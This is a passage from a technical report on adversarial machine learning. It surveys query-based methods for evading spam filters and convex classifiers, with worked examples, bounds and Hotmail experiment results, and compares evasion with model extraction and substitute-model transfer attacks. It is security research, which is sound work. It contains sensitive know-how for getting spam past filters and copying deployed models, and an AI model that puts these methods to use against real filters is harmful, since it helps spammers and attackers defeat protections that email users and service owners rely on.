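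This proves that linear classifiers with yes/no features are ACRE 2-learnable under uniform linear costs. With k changes out of n possible ones, a full round of attempts takes at most about k²n/2 queries, and at most n attempts succeed, so the total number of queries is polynomial.

The guarantee depends on every change having the same cost. In the earlier example of an email selling watches, removing "watches" got the email through at a cost of 10, while removing "free" and adding "meeting" got it through at a total cost of 2. If the attacker starts from the email without "watches", the search stops immediately, because undoing that change gets the email flagged and the algorithm never replaces one change with two. The resulting email costs five times the minimum.

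The attacker learns more about the filter from the algorithm for numerical features than from the one for yes/no features. The numerical algorithm recovers the filter's weights, or at least those large enough to matter, and with small enough ε and δ it copies the whole classifier. Tramèr and colleagues reused its line search to extract models in 2016. An attacker who has the weights can reuse them for another message or other costs and needs only a new final line search. The yes/no algorithm evades the filter without recovering its weights, so the spammer in the example never learns that "thesis" removes more points than "meeting" and has to start a new search for the next message.

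### The test on Hotmail filters

Lowd and Meek tested the second algorithm on two spam filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy. They had trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which the recipients had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. The filters used almost 290,000 yes/no features, and Lowd and Meek set each threshold so that the filter wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate test messages. They attributed some of that high error rate to inconsistent labelling by the volunteers.

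The researchers measured each attack by the number of words the simulated spammer added to a message or disguised so that the filter would not recognise them. The spammer could choose words from one of three lists: 23,000 English dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training messages, or 1,000 random English words that the filter used. For each combination of filter and list, the researchers ran the attack 1,000 times, starting each run from one spam message and one legitimate message. With access to the filters' weights, they could also calculate the smallest number of word changes needed and compare the attack's result with it.

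The basic search would have needed too many queries. With 20 changes and the dictionary list, a single round has 190 pairs of changes to replace and nearly 23,000 words to replace them with, or about 4.4 million attempts. Lowd and Meek reduced this by remembering failed attempts and testing fewer pairs. The proof requires only one pair that helps no more than the average pair, and if the 20 changes are divided into ten pairs, at least one of the ten must meet that condition. Testing only those ten pairs cuts a round to about 230,000 attempts and keeps the guarantee.

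| Word list and filter | Median changes | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary, maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common words, naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common words, maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
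| Random words, naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Random words, maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The worst result for every combination was 1.5 times the minimum, well below the guaranteed factor of 2. Short lists cut the median number of queries by a factor of ten or more, but required two extra changes against maximum entropy and eight to eleven against naive Bayes.

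These figures exclude the runs in which the attack failed at its first step because the spammer never found a sign witness. This happened in 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy. In this step, the spammer could swap any words in the bodies of the two messages, but the filters also used subject lines and headers, which sometimes determined the label by themselves. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could probably get around this by also changing the subject line or by starting from a different pair of messages, but they did not test either idea.

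The maximum entropy filter took fewer changes to evade than naive Bayes, even though it missed 31% less spam in Lowd and Meek's companion paper on good words. They explain this by comparing the filters' weights on a common scale, where adding words with a total weight of −1 is enough to get half of the blocked spam through. The most negative weight was −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter, so a single well-chosen word could have far more effect on the maximum entropy filter.

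Lowd and Meek concluded on a poster about the work that the algorithms were practical. That depends on what the spammer gains from sending 261,000 test emails, which here is a disguise for only one message. The companion paper describes attacks that give the spammer a list of words to add to any message, but don't guarantee near-minimal cost. The simpler attack, First-N, uses a witness search to find an email that the filter only just flags. It then adds dictionary words to this email one at a time and keeps those that get it through. First-N took about 3,100 queries against naive Bayes to find a list from which 59 words would get half of the blocked spam through. It took about 4,300 queries against maximum entropy, where 20 words were enough.

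The other attack, Best-N, looks for the strongest good words. It also collects words that make an email look more like spam, so that it can test the good words against them. The spammer adds one spammy word and one good word to the barely flagged email, and if the email now gets through, the good word outweighs the spammy one. The earlier figure of 30 words comes from this attack. It took 29 words to beat naive Bayes and only nine to beat maximum entropy, and finding them took about 62,000 and 69,000 queries respectively. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test emails reasonable for a list that gets 10 million messages delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

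## Evading convex classifiers without reconstructing them

Lowd and Meek's algorithm for numerical features evades a linear filter by measuring its weights, with one line search per feature. It does not obviously extend to filters with curved or many-sided boundaries. In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues instead search directly for a low-cost unflagged input, without measuring most of the boundary. Their method applies to a much broader class of filters than linear ones. A longer 2012 paper by Nelson and colleagues extends the analysis to other cost functions.

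### Filters with a convex side

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so a disc is convex but a ring is not. A classifier is convex-inducing if either its flagged inputs or its unflagged inputs form a convex set.

A filter's flagged set is convex when the filter flags only inputs that exceed the thresholds on several linear scores at once, because an intersection of convex sets is convex. It is also convex when the filter flags everything within some distance of a known attack.

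The unflagged set is convex for many anomaly detectors, which model normal activity and flag everything else. Some draw a sphere around the normal data. Others fit a bell curve in many dimensions and flag improbable inputs, so the unflagged inputs form an ellipsoid.

A halfspace has two convex sides, since a segment between two points on the same side of a flat boundary never crosses it.

An attacker who knows the filter can find the lowest-cost unflagged point more easily when the unflagged set is convex than when the flagged set is. Standard optimisation methods quickly find the lowest-cost point in a known convex set if the cost function is also convex, but finding the lowest-cost point outside a convex set is hard in general. But an attacker who can only make membership queries, and whose cost function is linear, needs far fewer queries when the flagged set is convex.

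### Searching in every direction at once

The attacker starts with a flagged ideal input, an unflagged input, and two bounds on the minimal cost of an unflagged input. The upper bound is the cost of the unflagged input the attacker already has, and the lower bound is a positive cost below which every input is flagged. The attacker then picks a cost C between the bounds and asks whether any input that costs C or less is unflagged.

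These inputs form a cost ball around the ideal input. Under Lowd and Meek's linear (ℓ1) cost, the ball is a diamond when there are two features and an octahedron when there are three. With n features it has 2n corners, and each corner differs from the ideal input in only one feature, which is either higher or lower.

Every point in the ball is a weighted average of the corners. If the flagged set is convex and contains all 2n corners, it therefore contains the whole ball, and C becomes the new lower bound. If any corner is unflagged, C becomes the new upper bound. Checking whether the ball contains an unflagged input takes at most 2n queries.

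The attacker repeats the test, each time setting C to the geometric mean of the two bounds, until their ratio is at most 1 + ε. If the ratio is G at the start, the number of rounds is

L = log₂(log₂ G / log₂(1 + ε)), rounded up.

The attacker can save queries by ending a round at the first unflagged corner and then dropping every direction whose corner at that cost was flagged. The ideal input is also flagged, so convexity means that every point between it and a flagged corner is flagged, and that direction contains no lower-cost unflagged input. Nelson and colleagues call the procedure multi-line search.

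Suppose a hidden filter flags (x₁, x₂) when x₁ is between 8 and 25 and x₂ is between 3 and 13. The attacker's ideal input is (20, 10), and each unit of change in either coordinate costs 1. The attacker knows that (28, 18) passes, at a cost of 16, and that every input costing 1 or less is flagged. With ε = 0.1, the search takes five rounds.

| Cost tested | Queries and answers | Bounds on the minimal cost |
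|---|---|---|
| 4 | (24, 10) flagged; (20, 14) unflagged | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | (20, 12), (18, 10) and (20, 8) flagged | 2 to 4 |
| 2.83 | (20, 12.83), (17.17, 10) and (20, 7.17) flagged | 2.83 to 4 |
| 3.36 | (20, 13.36) unflagged | 2.83 to 3.36 |
| 3.08 | (20, 13.08) unflagged | 2.83 to 3.08 |

After the first round, the attacker stops raising x₁, because (24, 10) was flagged at a cost of 4 and the attacker has already found a lower-cost input in another direction. The search ends after ten queries with (20, 13.08). The attacker doesn't know that the true minimum cost is 3, but the answers prove that no input costing 2.83 or less evades the classifier, so the result is at most 9% above the minimum.

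### How many queries the search needs

Multi-line search takes at most 2nL queries. With n = 1,000 features, a starting ratio of 1,000 and ε = 0.01, L is 10 and the limit is 20,000 queries.

The worst case for this search is a rounded flagged region, where the attacker can't rule out any direction until the end. Searching each direction fully before trying the next works well on round regions but badly on elongated ones. Nelson and colleagues therefore combine the two methods. The attacker runs K steps of binary search in one direction, then tests all the others at the lower bound this produces. If they are all flagged, the attacker has made K steps of progress with only slightly more queries than one round takes. If one is unflagged, the attacker can drop at least one direction for good. Setting K to about √L gives a total on the order of L + n√L queries.

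The improvement is modest in practice, because L is a logarithm of a logarithm and is seldom large. In the example with 1,000 features, the guarantee falls from 20,000 queries to 16,010. When L is 7 or less, the guarantee is no better than that of the simpler search.

Any algorithm needs at least n queries in the worst case, and at least L. The argument for n uses two filters that give the same answers to the attacker's queries. One flags every input whose cost is below the starting upper bound. The other flags only the small ball that the attacker already knows about, the flagged queries, and whatever else convexity requires. If there are fewer than n queries, they all lie in a flat slice of the space, so the second filter's region doesn't extend beyond the small ball on the side facing away from that slice. The second filter's minimal cost is therefore still the starting lower bound, while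 the first filter's is the upper bound, and no single input is nearly optimal for both.

A real attacker may not start with a lower bound. In that case, the attacker tries 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on of the known upper bound, moving to the next fraction whenever a direction is unflagged. This adds on the order of L + n queries. If the ideal input lies exactly on the boundary, no positive lower bound exists and the procedure never ends.

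Nelson and colleagues propose an unsound shortcut for linear classifiers, which is to search only in directions that lead towards the known unflagged input. Suppose a filter flags inputs for which 3x₁ + 2x₂ exceeds 44, the ideal input is (10, 10), and the known unflagged input is (11, 5). With the shortcut, the attacker can only raise x₁ or lower x₂, and the smallest change that evades the filter is to lower x₂ by 3. The full search would find a smaller one, which is to lower x₁ by 2.

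### When the unflagged set is the convex one

The corner test fails if the inputs that pass, rather than the flagged ones, form the convex set. Suppose the ideal input is (0, 0) and an anomaly detector passes only inputs within a Euclidean distance of 1 from (3, 3). Every corner of a diamond around (0, 0) has one feature at zero, so it is at least 3 away from (3, 3) and gets flagged. Yet (2.3, 2.3) passes, at an L1 distance of 4.6 from the ideal input. The test misses such inputs because it queries only corners, and a growing diamond first touches the disc in the middle of an edge.

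For this case, Nelson and colleagues use a randomised algorithm by Dimitris Bertsimas and Santosh Vempala that tests whether two convex sets overlap. Here the sets are the unflagged inputs and the ball of cost C. The algorithm repeats three steps.

1. **Sample the unflagged region.** From a known unflagged input, the attacker picks a random direction, uses queries to find how far the region extends that way, and jumps to a random point on that stretch. After on the order of n³ such moves, the point is close to uniformly distributed over the region.
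2. **Check the costs.** If any sampled point costs C or less, the sets overlap and the test is over.
3. **Cut the region.** Otherwise the attacker averages the samples and cuts the region in two through that average point, keeping the side that contains everything cheaper than the average.

The cut depends only on the cost function, so the attacker can make it without further queries. In the example, the average of the whole disc is (3, 3), which costs 6, so the attacker discards the half where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 6. The average of what remains is about (2.7, 2.7), which costs 5.4, and the next cut goes through that point. Each cut removes at least a third of the region with high probability. If on the order of n cuts produce no point that costs C or less, the attacker concludes that there probably isn't one and raises the lower bound.

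Each cut needs on the order of n samples and each sample needs on the order of n³ moves, so the total number of queries grows as n⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, n⁵ is 10^15, whereas multi-line search needs 20,000 queries. The lower bound is also less certain than the earlier one, because it holds only with high probability, while 2n flagged corners proved the earlier bound. An attacker who doesn't know which side is convex can run both searches and keep the result that requires the smaller change to the original instance.

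### Why the shape of the cost ball matters

An ℓp cost raises the size of the change in each feature to the power p, adds the results (with weights if some features cost more to change than others), and takes the p-th root. With p = 1, this is the linear cost. With p = 2 and equal weights, it is straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, it approaches the largest change to any single feature, which is called the ℓ∞ cost.

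When the unflagged set is convex, the random search works for every p of at least 1, because all these costs are convex. When the flagged set is convex, the result depends on how many flagged points it takes to enclose the cost ball. For p = 1, the ball is a diamond, and its 2n corners enclose it exactly. For p below 1, the ball curves inwards between the same corners, so they still enclose it. For p above 1, the ball bulges out between the corners, so if they are all flagged, the attacker can be sure only that a smaller ball inside the diamond is flagged too. For p = 2, the radius of that ball is smaller by a factor of √n, so with 100 features the attacker's result may cost ten times the minimum.

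The earlier two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose a second filter flags a kite-shaped region with corners at (25, 10), (20, 13), (8, 10) and (20, 3). It gives the same answers as the rectangular filter to all ten queries. Under the linear cost, both filters have a minimal cost of 3. Under straight-line distance, the rectangle's minimum is still 3, but the kite's is 2.57. The attacker's result has a distance of 3.08, which is 20% above the minimum if the filter is the kite, so the ten answers no longer guarantee a result within 10%.

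More queries fix this in two dimensions. Eight evenly spaced flagged points on a circle enclose a smaller circle whose radius is 92% as large, which is enough for ε = 0.1. In higher dimensions, the same precision requires far more points, because each covers only a small cap of the sphere and the cap's share of the surface shrinks exponentially with n. Nelson and colleagues prove that under straight-line distance every algorithm needs at least

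((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((n − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For ε = 0.1, this is about 1,100 queries with 10 features and 2 × 10^37 with 100. Even an attacker willing to pay twice the minimum needs over a million queries with 100 features.

The ℓ∞ ball is a cube with 2^n corners, compared with the diamond's 2n. With 20 features, the cube has 1,048,576 corners and the diamond has 40. Guaranteeing a cost less than twice the minimum again takes exponentially many queries.

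| Cost | Flagged set convex | Unflagged set convex |
|---|---|---|
| p below 1 | On the order of L + n√L | Hard in general, since the cost is not convex |
| p = 1 | On the order of L + n√L | On the order of n⁵ |
| p = 2 | Exponential in n for any fixed ε | On the order of n⁵ |
| Other p above 1 | Exponential in n for small ε | On the order of n⁵ |

The linear cost is the only one in the table with an efficient method in both columns.

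### What the attacker still does not know

Nelson and colleagues claim that near-optimal evasion does not require reverse engineering the boundary. The rectangle and the kite support this claim. An attacker who has finished the search can't tell whether the filter flags the rectangle, with area 170, or the kite, with area 85. The attacker also doesn't know whether (24, 12) is flagged, since only the rectangle contains it. But (20, 13.08) is a good answer for both filters.

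The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of features because multi-line search changes only one feature at a time. With n features, a box has n! times the volume of the smallest convex region that crosses the same lines at the same points, or 3,628,800 times for ten features.

Even against a linear classifier, the search does not recover the weights. The distance to the boundary along each feature would reveal them, but the attacker measures only the shortest distance accurately and learns only that the others are no shorter. In this case, the reduction in queries compared with Lowd and Meek's method is small, at most a factor on the order of √L. Avoiding reconstruction of the boundary reduces the number of queries much more when the filter can be any convex set.

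Learning a many-sided region exactly takes many queries because of its corners. *The Precision of Query Points as a Resource for Learning Convex Polytopes with Membership Queries* explains that a learner with only membership queries must check every corner, since an undiscovered halfspace may have cut it off. A box with 20 features has over a million corners.

Approximate learning also takes many queries, even though a learner who accepts small errors could ignore a few sliced corners. Goyal and Rademacher (2009), in *Learning convex bodies is hard*, start with the n-dimensional diamond, which has 2^n faces, and add a low pyramid to some of them. The pyramids are flat enough that the solid stays convex whichever faces have one. A query inside a possible pyramid shows only whether that pyramid exists.

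All the pyramids together add only 1/(n − 1) to the diamond's volume, or about 5% for 20 features, so a learner allowed that much error could ignore them. Goyal and Rademacher therefore divide the features into blocks, each with its own diamond and pyramids, and consider filters that flag an input only if every block lies inside its own solid. Small differences between solids multiply across the blocks, and if the pyramids are chosen carefully, any two of these filters flag almost entirely different inputs. Learning such a region to within a fraction ε of its volume takes 2^Ω(√(n/ε)) queries, so the exponent grows at least in proportion to √(n/ε). The bound holds even if the learner also receives random flagged inputs and has unlimited computing time.

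These regions are easy to evade under the linear cost. Suppose the ideal input is at the centre, each diamond's corners are at a distance of 1, and all changes cost the same. The pyramids rise from the faces and don't move the corners, so every filter in the family has a minimal cost of 1, and an input just beyond any corner is nearly optimal for all of them. Multi-line search finds such an input without determining whether the region has any pyramids.

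The claim depends on the cost function. Under straight-line distance, an attacker facing a convex flagged set may need exponentially many queries to evade it, even without reverse engineering the classifier.

### Combinations of linear classifiers

A filter may combine several linear classifiers. If it flags an input only when all of them do, its flagged set is convex, and if it flags an input when any of them does, its unflagged set is convex. The two searches therefore cover both designs when the features are numerical. *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* (Stevens and Lowd, 2013) studies such combinations specifically.

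Yes/no features make combinations of linear classifiers much harder to evade. The average of two emails is not an email, so convexity no longer lets an attacker infer the labels of a whole ball from a few answers. Suppose the ideal email contains 100 words, and removing each has a cost of 1. One linear classifier flags every email that contains any of the words. Another gives −1 point to each of 75 secret words and 1 point to each of the other 25, and flags any total above −74.5. The email with exactly the 75 secret words scores −75 and passes, while every other email scores at least −74.

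If the combined filter flags an email only when both classifiers do, just two emails get through. The empty one has a cost of 100, and the one with the secret words has a cost of 25. An attacker who starts with the empty email and wants a cost below four times the minimum has to find the secret words. There are about 2.4 × 10^23 possible sets of secret words, and each query tests only one. Against a single linear classifier, Lowd and Meek's second algorithm always gets within a factor of 2 of the minimum cost.

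If the same 100 features could take any numerical value, multi-line search would need to check only 200 directions. Changing any one feature by slightly more than 24.5 in the right direction evades the second classifier, and therefore the combined filter.

Some combinations of linear classifiers remain easy to evade with yes/no features. Suppose a filter flags an email when any of its linear classifiers does, each classifier looks at a separate group of words, and the attacker knows the groups. The attacker can copy the words of every group but one from the known unflagged email, so that the label depends on a single classifier. Running Lowd and Meek's search on each group then finds changes that cost at most twice the minimum for that group. Costs add across groups, so the email that combines these changes also costs at most twice the minimum.

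## Whether extraction is harder than evasion

An attacker can find a near-optimal way past a convex filter and still know little about it, which suggests that evasion is easier than extraction. Tramèr and colleagues also wrote in 2016 that model extraction "seems harder than evasion". They cited results from theory and practice, including Lowd and Meek's paper for both.

Lowd and Meek's paper only partly supports the claim that extraction is harder than evasion. It shows that an attacker can evade linear filters with few queries, but comparing the two problems also requires a lower bound on the queries needed to copy the same filters. The paper's hardness proof for linear filters concerns computing time rather than the number of queries, and its algorithm for numerical features evades the filter by extracting its weights. Whether the claim is true depends on how good the copy has to be and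 on whether "harder" means more queries or more computation.

### What an exact copy gives an evader

Evasion never needs more queries to the server than exact extraction does, provided the evader and the extractor face the same classifier, know the same hypothesis class and start with the same inputs. The evader can extract a functionally equivalent copy and send every further query to that copy.

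Evasion can take far fewer queries than extraction. For a linear filter with yes/no features, Lowd and Meek's search finds an input that evades the filter at no more than twice the minimum cost, without learning the filter's weights. When the set of flagged inputs is convex and costs are linear, an attacker can get close to the minimum cost even where building an approximate copy of the classifier takes exponentially many queries.

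Evasion can take more computing time than extraction. An extractor can quickly copy the earlier filter that flags forbidden pairs of words, but even with that copy, finding the fewest words to remove to evade the filter is NP-hard.

### A nearly perfect copy that misses the evasion

Lowd and Meek's example of a classifier with only two unflagged inputs also shows that an approximate copy can be much easier to obtain than a lowest-cost evasion. Finding the lowest-cost unflagged input can take exponentially many queries, but a copy that flags every input is wrong on only two.

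Suppose inputs have 30 yes/no features, and the attacker wants an unflagged input that differs from the ideal one in as few features as possible. Only two inputs are unflagged. The one the attacker already has differs from the ideal input in all 30 features, and the hidden one differs in 10. An extractor can submit the rule "always flagged" without making any queries. This copy is wrong on 2 of 2^30 inputs, or about one in 537 million. Tramèr and colleagues' check on 10,000 random inputs would reveal the error about once in 54,000 attempts.

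The evader has to find the hidden input, because the known one takes three times as many changes. Even an evader who knows that the hidden input is exactly 10 changes away has 30,045,015 candidates, and each query tests only one. An evader who doesn't know the distance and tries the nearest inputs first may have to go through all 53,009,102 inputs within 10 changes. By contrast, extraction to within two errors in a billion takes no queries here.

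A low average error can be misleading for real models too. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a spam-detecting decision tree in BigML's public gallery, and one of their attacks produced a copy that matched the original on 100.00% of uniformly random inputs but only 87.20% of test emails. Real emails presumably occupy a small part of the space of possible feature values, and random inputs seldom fall there.

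Measuring the error on ordinary email would have exposed this problem. But that measure gives little weight to unusual messages, and a message disguised to get past a filter may well be unusual.

### Error measures that preserve the ranking

A good copy guarantees a good evasion only if the error measure limits disagreement on the inputs that an evader might use. Full equivalence is not required, because it is enough for the copy to agree with the model on every input that costs no more than the unflagged input the evader already knows. The lowest-cost unflagged input is one of these, so the evader can find it by searching the copy.

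A copy with similar weights can also be enough for evasion. Suppose the real model is a halfspace with n numerical features and a weight vector of length 1, the copy's weight vector is within distance ε of the true one, and a unit of change costs the same for every feature. The evader picks the feature with the largest absolute weight in the copy and uses one line search on the real model to find how far to move it.

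Each weight in the copy is within ε of the true weight, so the chosen feature's true weight is at most 2ε below the largest true weight. The largest true weight is at least 1/√n, because the n weights' squares sum to 1. The evader's change is therefore at most 1/(1 − 2ε√n) times the minimum size. With 25 features and ε = 0.0001, this bound is about 0.1% above the minimum.

| How the extractor's copy is judged | Does a good copy guarantee a low-cost evasion? |
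|---|---|
| Agreement on every input | Yes, with no further queries |
| Agreement on every input that costs no more than the known unflagged one | Yes, with no further queries |
| Distance between weight vectors (halfspaces, numerical features, equal costs) | Yes, after one line search |
| Error on uniformly random inputs | No |
| Error on ordinary traffic | No |
| Accuracy on the original task | No |

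The 2016 claim is a theorem about queries for the first two measures. For the third, it holds up to one line search and a small excess in cost. Tramèr and colleagues themselves judged copies by their error on random inputs and on test data, and the claim is false in general for those measures. It may still hold for most trained models, but only experiments can show that.

### Copies that are reliable near a given input

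An intermediate measure asks the copy to be right about everything close to a typical input. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, define the error of a hypothesis h as

R_ρ(h, c) = Pr[h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z within ρ changes of x], with x drawn from D.

With ρ = 0, this is the ordinary PAC error. When ρ equals the number of features, the error is zero only if h is exactly right everywhere. Gourdeau and colleagues study learners who want classifiers that withstand evasion, but the measure is also useful to an attacker with a copy of the filter. If the error is at most ε, the copy correctly shows, for all but a fraction ε of the messages drawn from D, which changes to at most ρ features would get the message past the filter.

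This stronger guarantee can be hard to meet. Suppose inputs have 80 yes/no features and a filter flags only those that meet 40 particular conditions, each on a different feature. A random input meets them all with probability 2^−40, so a copy that never flags anything is almost perfect by the uniform measure. But a random input meets about half of the conditions, so changing about 20 features is often enough to reach a flagged input, which the copy labels wrongly.

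Gourdeau and colleagues prove that when inputs are uniform, a learner needs more than 2^ρ random examples or more than 2^(ρ−1) membership queries to reduce this error reliably. For ρ = 20, that is more than 1,048,576 examples or more than 524,288 queries. If the learner exceeds neither number, its average error over a random choice of such filters is more than 15/256, or almost 6%. The result holds no matter how far the queries are from the random examples.

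Yet Lowd and Meek's method for conjunctions identifies the same filter exactly with 80 queries, because it starts from a flagged input, which random examples almost never include. Much of the apparent difference between learning and evasion can therefore come from the starting inputs, so a fair comparison has to give the extractor and the evader the same ones.

Gourdeau and colleagues also consider a local equivalence query, which returns any disagreement between a hypothesis and the concept within a chosen radius of an example. With a radius of ρ, conjunctions become efficiently learnable under this measure for every distribution. With a smaller radius, no number of these queries is enough for some distributions. For example, suppose the only input that occurs has every feature absent. A filter that requires the first ρ features and one that requires the first ρ + 1 agree on every input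 fewer than ρ changes away. They differ on the input that has exactly the first ρ features, which is ρ changes away.

A server that returns only labels doesn't answer these queries. With 80 features, checking every input that differs from one example in exactly 20 features would take more than 10^18 membership queries.

### Evasion and robust learning

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) gives an example much like the classifier with two unflagged inputs. Each concept in the example's class labels a single point in the plane positive and every other point negative. The class has VC dimension 1, so PAC learning takes few examples. But no finite number of queries can reliably determine whether the positive point lies within a given distance of an input, even with some tolerance in the distance, because the positive point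 could always be one that nobody has queried.

They also connect the difficulty of evasion to robust learning, which trains a classifier to keep giving the correct label when someone slightly alters the input. Their theorem concerns an attacker who receives a set of inputs and, for each one, must find an allowed alteration that evades the classifier if one exists. The attacker may query only allowed alterations, and the number of queries may grow only in proportion to the number of inputs.

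If such an attacker exists for a class of VC dimension d, then by the theorem robust learning needs only on the order of t log² t examples, where t = d/ε². This is close to what ordinary agnostic learning needs. The theorem assumes that some classifier in the class is perfectly robust and that the class is compressible, meaning that a few labelled examples from any sample are enough to reconstruct a classifier in the class that fits the whole sample.

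In the proof, the learner adds the attacker's queries to the training sample, enlarging it by a constant factor. Any classifier in the class that correctly labels the enlarged sample is vulnerable on exactly the same original inputs as the true concept, so robust learning on the original sample reduces to ordinary learning on the enlarged one.

The theorem implies that if robust learning takes far more examples than this, no such attacker exists, even if many inputs would evade the classifier. This rules out only an attacker who always finds an evasion when one exists. A spammer who succeeds with half of the messages could still be efficient. The theorem also doesn't show whether extraction is harder than evasion, because it concerns how many examples an owner needs to train a robust model, while an extractor wants to copy a model that may not be robust.

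### Evading on one input or on many

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) does not require the attack to be optimal. The attacker knows the learning algorithm, the distribution of inputs and the correct labels, but not the training examples. After q queries, the attacker must commit to a plan for altering every possible input within a fixed distance. The attack succeeds if the plan causes at least half as many errors as the best plan available to someone who knows the model completely. The query complexity is the smallest q for which an attack succeeds with probability at least 0.99 over the choice of training examples.

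Their lower bound comes from counting. Each query has two possible answers, so q queries lead to at most 2^q different plans. Let s be the largest share of the possible trained classifiers against which any single plan succeeds, and let κ be the permitted probability of failure. Then 2^q plans succeed against a share of at most 2^q · s, so

q ≥ log2((1 − κ)/s).

If no plan works against more than one in a million of the classifiers that training might produce, an attacker who must succeed 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries.

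The same argument gives the bound of log2 N queries for extracting one of N models, except that in extraction each model requires a different output. An evader can use one plan against many models, so evasion needs fewer queries than extraction to the extent that such plans exist. Głuch and Urbanke describe the obstacle for evaders as the entropy of the decision boundary, meaning how unpredictable the boundary is to someone who doesn't know the training examples.

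Głuch and Urbanke compare two classifiers on an artificial task in which the two classes lie along parallel line segments of length m. The first is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Trained on 2m random points, it makes errors where one segment has a gap in its training points, and an attacker who finds one gap learns little about where the others are. Głuch and Urbanke prove that an attacker who must come within a certain constant factor of the best possible plan needs a number of queries at least proportional to m. The second classifier is a straight line, which they expect two binary searches to locate, however large m is.

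They say it is intuitively clear that a successful attack requires approximate knowledge of the boundary. This is plausible for their attacker, who has to alter inputs from the whole distribution, but the search against convex filters shows that a spammer with one message doesn't need this knowledge. As the number of messages to disguise grows, the spammer has to know more of the boundary, and evasion becomes more like extraction.

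The difference in difficulty between extraction and evasion is not always known. Głuch and Urbanke also study a simple neural network with d inputs whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, described by on the order of d² numbers. For a simplified model of the network's errors, they prove that evasion takes at least on the order of d queries, and they expect that an attack using on the order of d² exists. Evasion is much easier than determining all the numbers if on the order of d queries is enough, but it may be no easier if on the order of d² are needed.

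Greater accuracy also makes a model harder to evade in this sense, though the guaranteed minimum number of queries grows slowly. Suppose a model errs on a share δ of inputs, its errors are equally likely to fall anywhere, and a fully informed attacker could make it err on a share η. Głuch and Urbanke prove that an attacker without that information needs at least log2(η/3δ) queries. Earlier experiments with the ellipsoid network and 500 inputs estimated δ at about 10^−20 and η at about one half. Even with so low an error rate, the guaranteed minimum is only about 64 queries.

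### Evasion with a rough copy

Many attackers train a rough substitute for the hidden model rather than search it directly or copy it accurately. They find inputs that fool the substitute and use them against the original. An input that fools both is said to transfer. Šrndić and Laskov (2014), in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, used substitutes in attacks on PDFrate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, and substantially reduced its accuracy.

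Papernot and colleagues extended the approach to deep neural networks in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Tramèr and colleagues report that Papernot's substitute models agreed with the target on only about 80% of test inputs, but that inputs that fooled a substitute were still likely to fool the target. These results support the 2016 claim, since the attackers evaded models they had copied too poorly for most extraction purposes.

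However, they achieved a different kind of evasion from the one Lowd and Meek define. Transfer gives the attacker inputs that often work, but it doesn't guarantee that their cost is near the minimum. Transfer would not help against the classifier with two unflagged inputs, because a substitute that flags everything gives the attacker no inputs to try.

Average fidelity can overstate how well a copy matches the original on the inputs that matter to an evader. Jagielski and colleagues' identically trained networks, for example, agreed much less often on adversarial examples than on ordinary test images. Raising average agreement above 80% may therefore not help an evader as much as is commonly assumed. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) reflects that assumption when it describes high-fidelity copies as highly valuable for later attacks.

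*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) reports similar problems. Its copies agreed strongly with the original on a set of medical images, but randomly perturbed versions of a copy gave conflicting predictions for many inputs. The paper warns that a copy can look faithful overall and still differ from the original on specific inputs, but it leaves open how this affects transfer.

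*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit model explanations, notes that a copied decision tree can do well on natural test data while missing branches that no test input reaches. It recommends also testing on uniformly random inputs before claiming to have recovered a model's function. That would expose some missing branches, but a copy can score perfectly on random inputs and still misjudge many real emails, as BigML's spam tree shows.

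The type of substitute also affects transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) used different substitutes to alter 2,000 ImageNet photographs, then tested the altered images on other models. The images transferred better when the substitute had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify altered images correctly. The substitute's greater robustness may not explain this result, because *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that, among models that already had defences, more robust substitutes did not clearly produce more transferable inputs.

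That study ranked 68 defended image classifiers by how well they withstood a standard attack and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. The correlations between a substitute's robustness and transfer success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With only ten models, correlations of that size could be due to chance, but they don't rule out a moderate effect. The two findings are compatible because the first compares adversarially trained models with standard ones, while the second compares defended models with one another.

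Neither study used copies extracted from the target, so neither shows directly whether higher fidelity improves transfer. Testing that requires measuring both fidelity and transfer for the same copies. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) measures agreement on 10,000 test inputs and 4,000 random inputs separately, as well as transfer from 1,000 altered test inputs. Some of its target networks encode inputs randomly and can give the same input different labels, so even the best possible copy would not always agree with them.

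## What each answer reveals, from labels to explanations

So far, this report has compared extraction and evasion when the server returns only a label, but many services return more. A richer answer can reduce the number of queries needed to copy a linear model from hundreds to one, and some answers are inputs that evade the classifier.

### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is a linear classifier that also reports how confident it is. From d features it computes a score, w·x + β, where β is an offset, and returns

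p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + β)))

as the probability that the label is positive. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees p can undo this formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β.

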